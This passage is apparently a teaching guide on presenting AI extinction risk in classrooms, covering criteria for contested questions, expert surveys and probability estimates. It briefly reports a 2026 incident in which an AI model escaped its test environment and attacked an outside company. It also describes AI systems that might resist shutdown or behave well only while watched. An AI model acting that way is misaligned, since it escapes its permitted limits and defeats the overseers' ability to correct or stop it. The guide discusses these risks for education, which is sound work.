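The main difficulty with Hand's test is deciding who judges what is reasonable. Petrovic argues that Hand needs to explain where the standards come from, and describes Brett Bertucio's argument that power shapes these judgements so much that the test ends up resembling the behavioural one. The worry applies to AI, where many of the people who know most about the most capable systems work for the companies that sell them. In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) surveys the objections and still defends his test.

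*When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) offers a version that is easier to use. Most teachers can't weigh the evidence in a specialist field, so Tillson suggests they teach a claim as true only when experts agree on it. A history teacher with no training in machine learning can at least find out whether the people who have studied a claim agree about it.

### The tests applied to extinction

The claim "AI could cause human extinction this century" is open by the behavioural criterion, because Evan Hubinger and Gary Marcus disagree about it, as do many members of the public. It would be just as open by that criterion if all the informed people agreed and only the public were divided.

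Under the epistemic criterion, the answer depends on the word "could". If it means only that nobody can rule extinction out, the claim is close to settled, because denying it would require showing that extinction by AI is impossible. That is a much stronger claim than Marcus's statement that he knows of no realistic scenario. However, students learn very little from this version of the claim. If "could" means that there is a serious chance, the claim is open, since researchers who know the arguments well disagree about it. A teacher should therefore reword the claim before asking a class to discuss it. Otherwise, some students may argue that extinction is possible while others argue that it is unlikely, without noticing that these views are compatible.

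The political criterion doesn't help decide whether to teach AI extinction risk as an open question. Public values give everyone a reason to avoid extinction, but they are not evidence about whether AI will cause it. If every question that public values leave unsettled were taught as open, the boiling point of water would be too. The criterion is more useful for questions such as whether a company may expose everyone to a small risk of death without their agreement.

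| Criterion | Is "there is a serious chance of extinction" open? | What would close the question |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Yes, because people disagree | People stop disagreeing, for good reasons or bad ones |
| Epistemic | Yes, because informed people can reasonably hold either view | Evidence strong enough to make one view unreasonable |
| Political | The test doesn't fit; taken literally, yes | No discovery about AI, since only public values count |

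*The Political Classroom* (Hess and McAvoy, 2015) proposes a variant of the political test, in which teachers present a political issue as open once it has traction in public decision-making, for example on ballots, in courts or in legislatures. By this test, whether to pause AI development was certainly open by September 2026, when Bernie Sanders promised a bill. The variant helps teachers choose which policies deserve a lesson, but it works poorly for factual questions, because a senator's bill doesn't change the evidence about extinction.

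For factual claims about AI, the epistemic criterion is the best of these tests, and expert agreement is the practical sign that a question is settled. Some teachers will feel that the stakes change this, because if humanity might die out, it would be irresponsible not to persuade students of the danger.

Tillson gives a good answer. He is especially concerned with "momentous propositions", claims that it would be harmful to be wrong about. One example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. People who know this have a moral duty to tell others, but the duty depends on the claim being known. Where people can reasonably hold contrary views, Tillson thinks it wrong to teach one of them as true, however much is at stake. The stakes are still a reason to give the subject class time. Hand has argued that children are entitled to learn how to judge religious claims that merit serious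 consideration, make a practical difference to people's lives and need distinctive skills to assess. Much the same could be said of claims about advanced AI risk.

### How climate lessons opened a settled question

More than 95% of active climate scientists attribute recent global warming to human activity. To find out what American students hear about it, Plutzer, McCaffrey and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,500 public middle and high school science teachers during the 2014–15 school year (*Climate confusion among U.S. teachers*, 2016).

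Among teachers who spent at least an hour on global warming, 54% emphasised the scientific consensus. But 31% emphasised both the consensus and the claim that many scientists think the warming is natural. Another 10% emphasised only the supposed natural causes, and 5% emphasised neither. A student taught both views would reasonably have concluded that climate scientists were split.

Outside pressure explains little of this, since only 4.4% of teachers reported any pressure not to teach climate change. Ignorance of expert opinion probably explains more. Only 30% of middle-school teachers and 45% of high-school teachers chose the correct range, 81% to 100%, when asked what proportion of climate scientists think humans are the main cause of climate change. Plutzer told Science News Explores, in *Why teachers send mixed messages on climate science*, that unsure teachers may "tread lightly and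 try to be balanced". Teachers' political ideology also predicted their approach better than any measure of their education or knowledge, and those most opposed to government protecting people from themselves were the most willing to teach "both sides".

The survey is more than ten years old and relies on teachers' accounts of their own lessons. Still, the same thing could easily happen with AI, where teachers have even less training and expert opinion is harder to gauge. A teacher who doesn't know what experts think may present every claim as "some say this, some say that," including claims that no informed person disputes. Asking a class to debate whether any AI developers are worried would be false balance, because some have said publicly, under their own names, that they are.

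Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* reviews a book that separates topics on which only the public is divided, such as evolution and global warming, from those on which experts disagree too. According to the book, teachers should defend expert judgement on the first kind. Extinction by AI is a topic of the second kind, so a teacher who treats Marcus like a climate change denier or Hubinger like a crank is wrongly applying an approach suited to climate change.

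### How AI lessons close an open question

*Existential Threats*, a page of classroom activities for the International Baccalaureate's Theory of Knowledge course, presents two disputed claims as facts. The first is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in many abilities, is "not on the horizon yet". This would reassure students, though some leading developers expect such AI soon. The second is that existing narrow AI already poses an "immediate existential risk". This would frighten students about present systems, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged unable to cause a loss of human control. The page's example is swarms of autonomous weapons, which could kill many people, but it gives no argument that they could kill everyone.

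In the activity that follows, small groups rank threats such as an asteroid, a pandemic and an "AI singularity" by seriousness, and each group must reach a consensus. The page deliberately leaves "seriousness" vague, and students later discuss the good question of how hard it was to agree. But a student with a reasonable minority view about AI has to give it up for the group to finish.

De la Higuera and Iyer (2024) take more care in a chapter of *AI for Teachers*, a textbook. They outline the open letters about AI's dangers and the reply that talk of extinction hides more urgent problems, and they tell teachers that the debate isn't over. But when they ask whether any position is sound, they answer that "both positions are probably sound". Two positions can both be reasonable without both being right. If AI does cause human extinction, the people who called it impossible will have been wrong.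 Students should learn that an open question may have a correct answer even if nobody can demonstrate it yet. Otherwise, they may decide that it's all opinion and stop thinking about it.

Teachers can also accidentally present an open question as settled. McAvoy's *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* describes an economics teacher who remarks during a lecture that the economy has improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they're talking about. McAvoy and Hess call this "political seepage". The teacher probably thinks she is stating a fact, and research McAvoy cites found that teachers who make such slips usually don't remember them. In a computing lesson, the equivalent might be "don't worry, it's only autocomplete" or "of course, none of this will matter once we have superintelligence." Raising an eyebrow at one student's answer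 and nodding at another's can have the same effect.

### Sorting AI statements

Teachers can use the following statements to plan a unit, or give them to students without the labels to sort. Tillson suggests that directive and non-directive teaching may differ partly in which answers a teacher can mark wrong, which gives teachers a useful check. If it would be unfair to mark down a well-informed student for denying a statement, the statement isn't an established fact.

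| Statement | Group | Why |
|---|---|---|
| During a hacking test in 2026, an AI model got out of its closed environment and attacked an outside company. | Established fact | This is a documented event. What it means is a separate question. |
| Some senior AI developers say AI could kill everyone, and some experienced researchers disagree. | Established fact | Both groups have said so publicly. |
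| Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. | Established fact | This is happening now, and investigators can examine cases. |
| No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of those in dispute. | Established fact | True as of December 2026. |
| There is a serious chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. | Experts disagree | Informed people reasonably hold both views. |
| AI far more capable than people will exist within ten years. | Experts disagree | This is a forecast, and forecasts differ widely. |
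| The 2026 attack was an early sign that people could lose control of AI. | Experts disagree | The event is known, but people dispute its significance. |
| Researchers will learn to control superintelligence before anyone builds it. | Experts disagree | No agreed method exists, but researchers may find one. |
| A 1% chance of extinction is too high a price for the benefits of AI. | Question of value | Measurement can't settle how much risk is acceptable. |
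| Governments should deal with present harms from AI before future catastrophes. | Question of value | The answer depends partly on what people owe future generations. |
| Governments should pause the development of more capable AI. | Question of value, with disputed facts | People can agree about the danger but not about the pause. |

The statements about the 2026 attack are worth teaching together. If students object, as dvd's did, that the model was only following orders, the teacher should point out that its orders didn't cover that company. Students can then reasonably disagree about whether the model was out of control or took a badly written instruction too far.

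Whether to support the proposed pause is a question of both fact and value. One student may oppose it because they think extinction is very unlikely, and another because they think a pause would hand the lead to a less careful country. A third may accept that the danger is serious but believe that the medical benefits of AI justify it. A vote for or against won't reveal these reasons. It helps to ask each student which of their factual beliefs would change their mind about the pause if it turned out to be false. A student who can't name one is probably relying on a value judgment.

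Some questions of value can be taught as settled, too. For example, a teacher doesn't need to find someone to argue that it's acceptable for companies to lie to the public about dangerous test results.

The factual labels will also go out of date. Unlike the basic science of the greenhouse effect, a statement about what AI systems can't do may be false by the end of term. Teachers should date each factual statement and recheck it before reusing the list.

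### Whether teachers should say what they think

Sooner or later a student will ask, "Do *you* think AI is going to kill us?" The best evidence on how to respond comes from Hess and McAvoy's study of American social studies classes. McAvoy distinguishes sharing a view (presenting it as one among many) from advocating it (trying to persuade). Of the 518 students surveyed, 79% thought it was fine for teachers to share their opinions. Students did object to teachers who "push" or "preach".

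About 77% of the students didn't expect to adopt a teacher's view, though 41% suspected that other students would. Hess and McAvoy found no evidence that classes moved towards their teachers' politics. But the 23% who thought they might be swayed were more likely to be from poorer families and to know little about politics. Students whose teachers kept their views to themselves said they had to think harder and felt more responsible for taking part. Almost all students approved of their own teacher's policy on whether to share political views.

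These findings concern political issues, on which many teenagers already have some loyalties and knowledge. Most students have few loyalties and little knowledge on advanced AI risk, so more of them may be like the 23%. A teacher's opinion about extinction can also frighten students in a way that an opinion about taxes can't. Both are reasons for teachers not to share their opinions at the start of a unit.

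A teacher's opinion does less harm when it is shared at the end of a unit. McAvoy describes a teacher whose class had spent two weeks on gun rights when a student asked what he thought. He said it was for them to decide, and asked someone from each side to give the best argument for the view they disagreed with. McAvoy thinks the teacher could also have shared his opinion along with his doubts, because students who have worked through competing evidence are harder to sway.

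If teachers refuse to share their view without explaining why, students may take it for indifference or fear, as Ursell Austin did with her teachers' silence about nuclear war. A teacher who doesn't want to answer should say why, for instance, "I'd like you to work out your own view before you hear mine." One who does answer might say, "I think the danger is real enough to take seriously, but I'm not sure how big it is, and people who know much more than I do disagree." A sceptical teacher can be just as open about their doubts. Neither should give a personal estimate of the chance of extinction, because students may remember the number long after they have forgotten the caveats.

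Whether parents object to a teacher sharing an opinion may depend on whether they agree with it. *Americans' Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools* (Torres, 2026) found that 57% of American adults thought state schools should not promote particular political views. But in an experiment in the same survey, Democrats and Republicans were about one and a half times as likely to object when a teacher disclosed a vote for the other side's presidential candidate. Opinion on AI risk doesn't follow party lines so neatly, but a teacher shouldn't assume that parents who welcome one opinion will accept a different one.

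### The Beutelsbach consensus in Germany

German civics teachers have a widely accepted set of principles for such situations. In 1976, when German educators were bitterly divided over political teaching, a regional civic education agency held a conference in the town of Beutelsbach. Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, sets out the principles that came from it:

- Teachers must not overwhelm students, by whatever means, in order to give them "desirable opinions".
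- Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and political affairs.
- Students should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence it. A later version adds responsibility for society as a whole.

The ban on overwhelming students is perhaps the most useful principle for AI lessons, because it covers methods as well as content. A teacher who presents every view of extinction fairly could still break the ban by opening with a terrifying film. The last principle also matters for preventing fatalism, since a student who has learned only that experts disagree may see nothing they can do.

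Reinhardt adapts the teacher's role to the class. If students already disagree, the teacher can simply moderate. If they all agree, the teacher should introduce the missing views. If they aren't interested, a provocative opinion may engage them, provided the teacher explains the tactic later. The teacher should therefore present the best case for worry to a class that laughs at AI risk, and the sceptics' views to one that thinks everyone is doomed. But pretending to believe that humanity is finished would be reckless, because some students may not be reassured by the later explanation. It's safer to quote a researcher who holds that view.

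The consensus doesn't require teachers to be neutral about everything. Education International's *Teachers must not be neutral* (2026) describes a broad German alliance that wants better support for teachers who confront racism, disinformation and anti-democratic tendencies. Teachers can support democracy in this way and still let students decide for themselves whether AI is likely to kill them.

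### The law and guidance in England

Schools in England have a legal duty to be politically impartial. Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 prohibits promoting partisan political views in teaching. Section 407 requires local authorities, governors and heads to take "such steps as are reasonably practicable" to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" on political issues. Equivalent rules apply to academies and independent schools.

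The government's guidance, *Political impartiality in schools*, last updated in March 2025, explains the terms using a 2007 court case, *Dimmock*, about distributing a climate film to schools. "Partisan" means one-sided, and political views are those expressed with a political purpose, such as changing the law. Political parties, charities and campaign groups can all hold them. Balance means being "fair and dispassionate" and doesn't require equal time for every view.

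The closest example to AI risk in the guidance is climate change. Teaching the science of it is not teaching a political issue, and schools needn't present unsubstantiated claims that humans aren't causing it. Possible solutions may be political, so teachers should cover them in a balanced way. By analogy, a teacher can state as fact that the 2026 attack happened and explain how AI systems work, but should present different views on whether to pause development. The likelihood of extinction falls between these cases. It is a factual question, but there is no consensus on the answer, and campaigners and companies both raise it for political ends. When schools aren't sure whether a topic is political, the guidance advises them to give a balanced factual account and avoid promoting a view. The epistemic criterion leads to the same approach for extinction.

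Teachers in England may express personal opinions, but under the guidance, they should avoid sharing political ones unless they are confident that this won't amount to promoting them. If they do share one, they should make clear that it isn't a fact and that others disagree. They can explain what different campaign groups want and how to find out more, but shouldn't suggest that pupils join a particular group or protest. A teacher who supports a pause on AI can therefore teach about the campaign for one but can't ask the class to sign its petition.

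The guidance doesn't cover further education colleges, 16 to 19 academies or universities, so seventeen-year-olds in the same town may be taught under different rules. The guidance may also change soon. According to Tes' *Antisemitism review* (2026), the government said in October that it would strengthen the guidance after Sir David Bell's review of antisemitism in schools. Tes' *Tories plan teacher impartiality training amid 'brainwashing' fears* (2026) reports that the Conservatives have promised tougher rules and compulsory training on contentious issues. Schools should check the current version before planning a unit.

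## Explaining expert disagreement and probability estimates

Students who hear that extinction by AI is an open question will probably want to know what the experts think. Researchers' estimates run from 0% to 100%, so no single figure captures their views. Two figures still circulate, "5%" and "one in six", and both come from the same people's answers to the same question.

### Two averages from one survey

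*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The organisers asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer, the middle one when all the answers are put in order, was 5%. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, was 16.2%.

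Ten invented estimates, in per cent, show how this can happen:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 48, 70

The two middle numbers are both 5, so the median is 5. The numbers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2. The two most worried people account for 118 of the 162. If the person who said 70 had said 7 instead, the mean would drop to 9.9 and the median would stay at 5.

A student who hears only "5%" may think experts roughly agree that the risk is small, although two of these ten people think the chance is close to even or higher. If the student hears only "16%", they may think a typical researcher believes this, although nobody on the list gave a figure close to it and seven of the ten gave lower ones. Students may also mistake either figure for a measurement, like the failure rate of a car part, when both are summaries of guesses.

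The real answers were about as spread out as the invented ones. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. A teacher can put the ten numbers on the board as dots along a line and have students work out both averages before they see any headline. The dots should stay on the board afterwards, because they show what experts think better than either average does.

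Wording affected the results too. Grace and colleagues also asked all participants to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. "Extremely bad", with extinction as the example, again got a median of 5%, but a mean of only 9%. A different random group estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control alone, and their median was 10%. The higher median makes no sense if the estimates are careful calculations, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all the ways combined.

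Critics of the survey have two main complaints. One is that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead organiser, answers this fairly well. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 15% of those invited took part, and researchers who had given little thought to the social effects of very capable AI had the same 5% median as the whole group. The other complaint is that most respondents probably weren't doing a careful risk analysis, as the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some respondents said they had hardly thought about the subject before, but those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates.

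The survey works well for teaching about averages, but it is now three years old and AI has changed a great deal since, so teachers should present it as history.

### Newer surveys and forecasts

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in two different futures. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's summary, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths, but not extinction.

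| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| By 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are probably the most useful for a class because they split one vague question into two clearer ones: how fast will AI improve, and how dangerous would that be? Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. Students shouldn't average the 2% and the 10%, since neither figure accounts for how likely slow or rapid progress is.

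The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The public was less worried than the experts on this question, with a median of 35%.

Other recent surveys measure different things, and headlines can make them seem to conflict. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". When the team asked what one thing about AI worried researchers most, only 3% named existential risks. Like Pew's open question to teenagers, this question measured priorities, so it can't show that the other 97% think extinction is impossible. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most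 about false information. The team did have a point when it complained, as quoted in Tech Brew (2025), that researchers' varied opinions are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

Support for a policy isn't an estimate of extinction risk either. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could easily agree with them, as could someone worried mainly about jobs. Before using the figure, a teacher should find out who took part and exactly which options they were given.

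Students may also put the question to a chatbot. Kauk did this with 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. A student who asks three chatbots may mistake similar answers for independent agreement, when all three are probably repeating what people have written.

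### Why estimates are hard to compare

The warnings of September 2026 brought new personal estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them in a note, with the time spans and conditions that news reports often leave out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from people worried about AI risk, quotes company leaders and scientists. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, covers 24 areas of risk.

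| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reportedly) | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
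| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None stated | None stated |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 10% | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
| Experts in *Prioritizing Risks from AI* | More than 10% in each of 18 areas | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or harm to civilisation on a similar scale | Five years | Business as usual |

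Several of these people give a figure of about 10%, but they are estimating different things. Hubinger means the death of everyone within a decade. The 272 experts would count a $100 billion loss, which one very bad hurricane can cause, as a catastrophe. Someone who expected many disasters on that scale but no extinction could accept the experts' figure and reject Hubinger's.

The conditions attached to a question can affect people's estimates as much as the outcome it asks about. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the 2023 question to people attending a talk at Harvard, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people they could track was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' median. However, these people had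 chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they picked from ranges instead of naming a number. AI had also advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. With these differences between the surveys, nobody can tell how much of the gap the extra condition caused.

Forecasts also vary between professions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert at 3%. AI experts know the technology better, while superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, though mostly on questions that are settled within a few years. In the same tournament, according to AI Impacts, one group's extinction estimates fell almost a millionfold after the organisers showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked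 for answers in the form "1 in X". Researchers have apparently seen an effect this large only once, but it is a good reason not to argue over whether the true figure is 3% or 5%.

Lists of famous people's estimates add their own errors. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of the field, at about 50%, using a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Axios gives Hinton's figure as 10–20%. The same paper credits Yann LeCun, another pioneer, with "a confident 0%", but Axios reports that he considers any number a wild guess and AI doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger, but both consider such numbers guesses. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," Hinton told CNN. There is no standard way to calculate an extinction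 estimate, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and there are no past cases to check one against.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't stop students from interpreting a risk estimate differently. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. If students privately write down what percentage they think "meaningful" stands for, their answers will probably vary widely. Teachers can also give students a number and ask them to describe it in words. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Some students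 will interpret the same number as a 90% chance that everything will be fine. They may agree with Nanda about the facts but disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

### The case for worry

The worried researchers' argument starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that outperform humans at nearly all mental work, and are making quick progress. Developers don't write such a system's aims line by line. They train it until it behaves well on the tests they can think of, so it may have learned something slightly different from what they meant. The argument doesn't require AI to become conscious or to hate people. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, sums up the danger as getting exactly what you ask for, not what you want. More than half of the researchers who considered Russell's argument in the 2023 survey called it a very important problem or one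 of the most important in the field.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that some of the same things help a system succeed whatever its goal is. A system whose only goal is to keep a website running still has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't run the website while it is off. More computers and more money would help too. A capable system could therefore resist control even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

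People might still catch the problem in time, but that gets harder as systems improve. A teacher can mark an essay because they understand it, but researchers don't yet have a reliable way to check the work of a system that understands far more than they do. Such a system could also behave well only while someone is watching. Each company is also afraid of falling behind its rivals. People learn from accidents with most technologies, but the worried researchers fear that the first serious accident with this kind of AI could be impossible to undo.

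### The case for doubt

Sceptics reply that this argument assumes software has motives, which it may not have. They say that being good at solving problems is separate from wanting things, and that humans do both because evolution produced both. A language model can explain how to seize power without being inclined to do so. The students in dvd's classes made a version of this point when they said that AI does nothing until somebody types a prompt. People who are worried about AI answer that companies now sell agents that pursue a task for hours, but a sceptic can accept that and still doubt that an agent would turn against the people who gave it the task.

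Many sceptics also distrust forecasts that extend a rising line on a graph. Technologies often hit unexpected limits, and a system that excels at mathematics may still fail at practical jobs in factories, laboratories and armies. Killing every human, including those on remote islands, would require success at many such jobs while billions of people tried to prevent it. Smaller failures would probably have alarmed governments into acting long before then.

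Another argument comes from engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 research papers on AI safety published up to late 2023 and found that most dealt with practical faults, such as systems that break down when their data contain errors or when someone deliberately tries to fool them. They compare this work to the way people made aircraft and medicines safer, through testing, monitoring and repair. They don't deny that extreme risks deserve attention, but they are concerned that treating safety as mainly about extinction puts off people who could help but doubt the extreme predictions. The comparison is weaker for extinction risks, because aircraft became safer partly through the study of crashes, and the researchers who worry about extinction doubt that anyone would survive to study an AI catastrophe.

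Some sceptical arguments about AI are out of date. In a survey published in February 2025, one expert wrote that language models lacked the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. About a year later, Kestin and Soares pointed to new results in theoretical physics that AI had helped to produce. Teachers should drop that argument, but the claim that AI has no aims of its own doesn't depend on it.

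Simple arithmetic shows how reasonable people can reach very different estimates. Suppose a catastrophe through loss of control requires four things: companies build AI far more capable than people, it pursues something they didn't intend, they fail to stop it, and the result is permanent. A person who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Someone who gives each step 60% gets 13%, and someone who gives each step 30% gets under 1%. Students can choose their own four numbers and then find the step on which they differ most from a neighbour, which is much more useful to argue about than the total. The method can mislead, because splitting a step in two tends to lower the total even when the danger hasn't changed. These four steps also leave out misuse.

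### A survey of why experts differ

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with research or professional experience of AI, whose answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have their own goals, that "we can always just turn off our AIs" and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

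The people in the tool cluster also knew fewer AI safety terms. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. This is possible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. People who find a theory unconvincing have little reason to learn its terms, so the doubt may have come first. Field recruited most of the safety specialists through an AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated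 was only 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning. Participants' opinions hardly changed after they read a short article, which in most cases warned about AI or technology. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, one might expect slightly more change, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

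A teacher shouldn't tell students that sceptics just haven't done the reading. The tool and agent views are still useful for introducing the disagreement, because students can usually say which one sounds more like the AI they use. The camps also overlap. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but a debate with only two sides leaves out the people who do.

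### How people react to expert disagreement

None of the main experiments on communicating expert opinion tested teenagers learning about advanced AI risk. Most used adults, and many were about climate change, so they are more useful for anticipating likely mistakes than for proving what will work in a classroom.

Climate communicators often tell people how strongly scientists agree. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (Sander van der Linden and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 1,104 American adults. Reading that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Their own beliefs and worry changed much less. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues, 2024) repeated the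 test with 10,527 people. The message again made people's ideas of what scientists think a good deal more accurate, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary). It changed belief in climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation at most and didn't directly increase support for public action.

No consensus statement of this kind about extinction by AI would be true, and teachers have reason to be suspicious of anyone who offers one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims is a significant threat, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% in Field's survey. Karanam's headline overstates the case in the other direction. Teachers can report agreement on narrower points, such as the 70% of researchers in the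 2023 survey who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, as long as they give the date. Even then, the climate results suggest that students will learn something about expert opinion without changing their own views on AI much.

False balance is the opposite mistake. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) gave participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling the issues on which experts mostly agreed from those on which they were split.

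Experts on AI are divided, so presenting both sides isn't in itself false balance. But a class that watches Hubinger debate Gary Marcus will probably picture two equal camps, even after studying the ten dots. In the invented list, a debate between the person who said 0 and the person who said 70 would leave out the other eight. It is better to use three or four speakers, including someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth preventing, and to return to the dots afterwards.

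Teachers may be able to admit uncertainty without losing much of their students' trust if they give a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Adding a range to a figure made people see it as less certain but barely reduced their trust in it or its source. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust slightly more. "Most answers were between 0% and 70%" is therefore probably safer than "experts aren't sure". These findings apply only partly to AI risk, because the ranges in the experiments surrounded facts that someone had tried to measure, while the range for AI comes from people who disagree.

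Audiences seem to find expert disagreement harder to accept than a margin of error. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges tended to have neutral or good effects, while conflict among experts was the kind of uncertainty most likely to have bad effects. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people with less education and weaker number skills tended to blame such conflicts more on experts' incompetence, while others were more willing to accept that the world is complicated and partly random.

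Hiding the disagreement about AI would be dishonest, and students would soon find out. Teachers can explain it before students come up with their own explanations, such as the theory among dvd's students that companies talk up extinction to distract people. Commercial motives are worth discussing, but they can't fully explain the disagreement, since some of the people who are worried have no financial stake in AI and some of the sceptics work for AI companies. That is a good reason to teach the arguments before the probability estimates.

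### A paragraph to read aloud

The following wording is for students of about 14 and over.

> Nobody knows how likely it is that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away our control over our own future, because it has never happened and we can't measure it. In 2023, more than 1,300 AI researchers made a guess. Half of them said 5% or less. Some said zero, and a few said 70% or more. AI has improved a lot since then, and in 2026 a group of experts said the danger of a huge disaster depends heavily on how fast it keeps improving. Some of the people who build these systems are worried, while some people who have studied AI for decades doubt the danger. They disagree about whether a very capable AI would ever act against the people who made it, whether we could stop it if it did, and whether we'd get a warning in time. One side may turn out to be right, but we can't tell which by counting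 how many experts are on each side. You don't have to pick a number today. We'll look at the reasons on each side, and you can change your mind as often as you like.

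## How strongly to state the danger

If a teacher reads out an accurate paragraph about extinction in the voice of a film trailer, then shows a picture of a ruined city instead of a diagram, the lesson becomes a fear appeal, a message that tries to change belief or behaviour by stressing a threat. Health campaigners have used fear appeals for decades, most visibly on cigarette packets, and researchers have tested them in hundreds of experiments. The researchers nearly always count a message as successful if people agree with it or do what it recommends. A lesson on advanced AI risk should instead leave students understanding a dispute, so this research is more useful for seeing what could go wrong than for deciding what to say.

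### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

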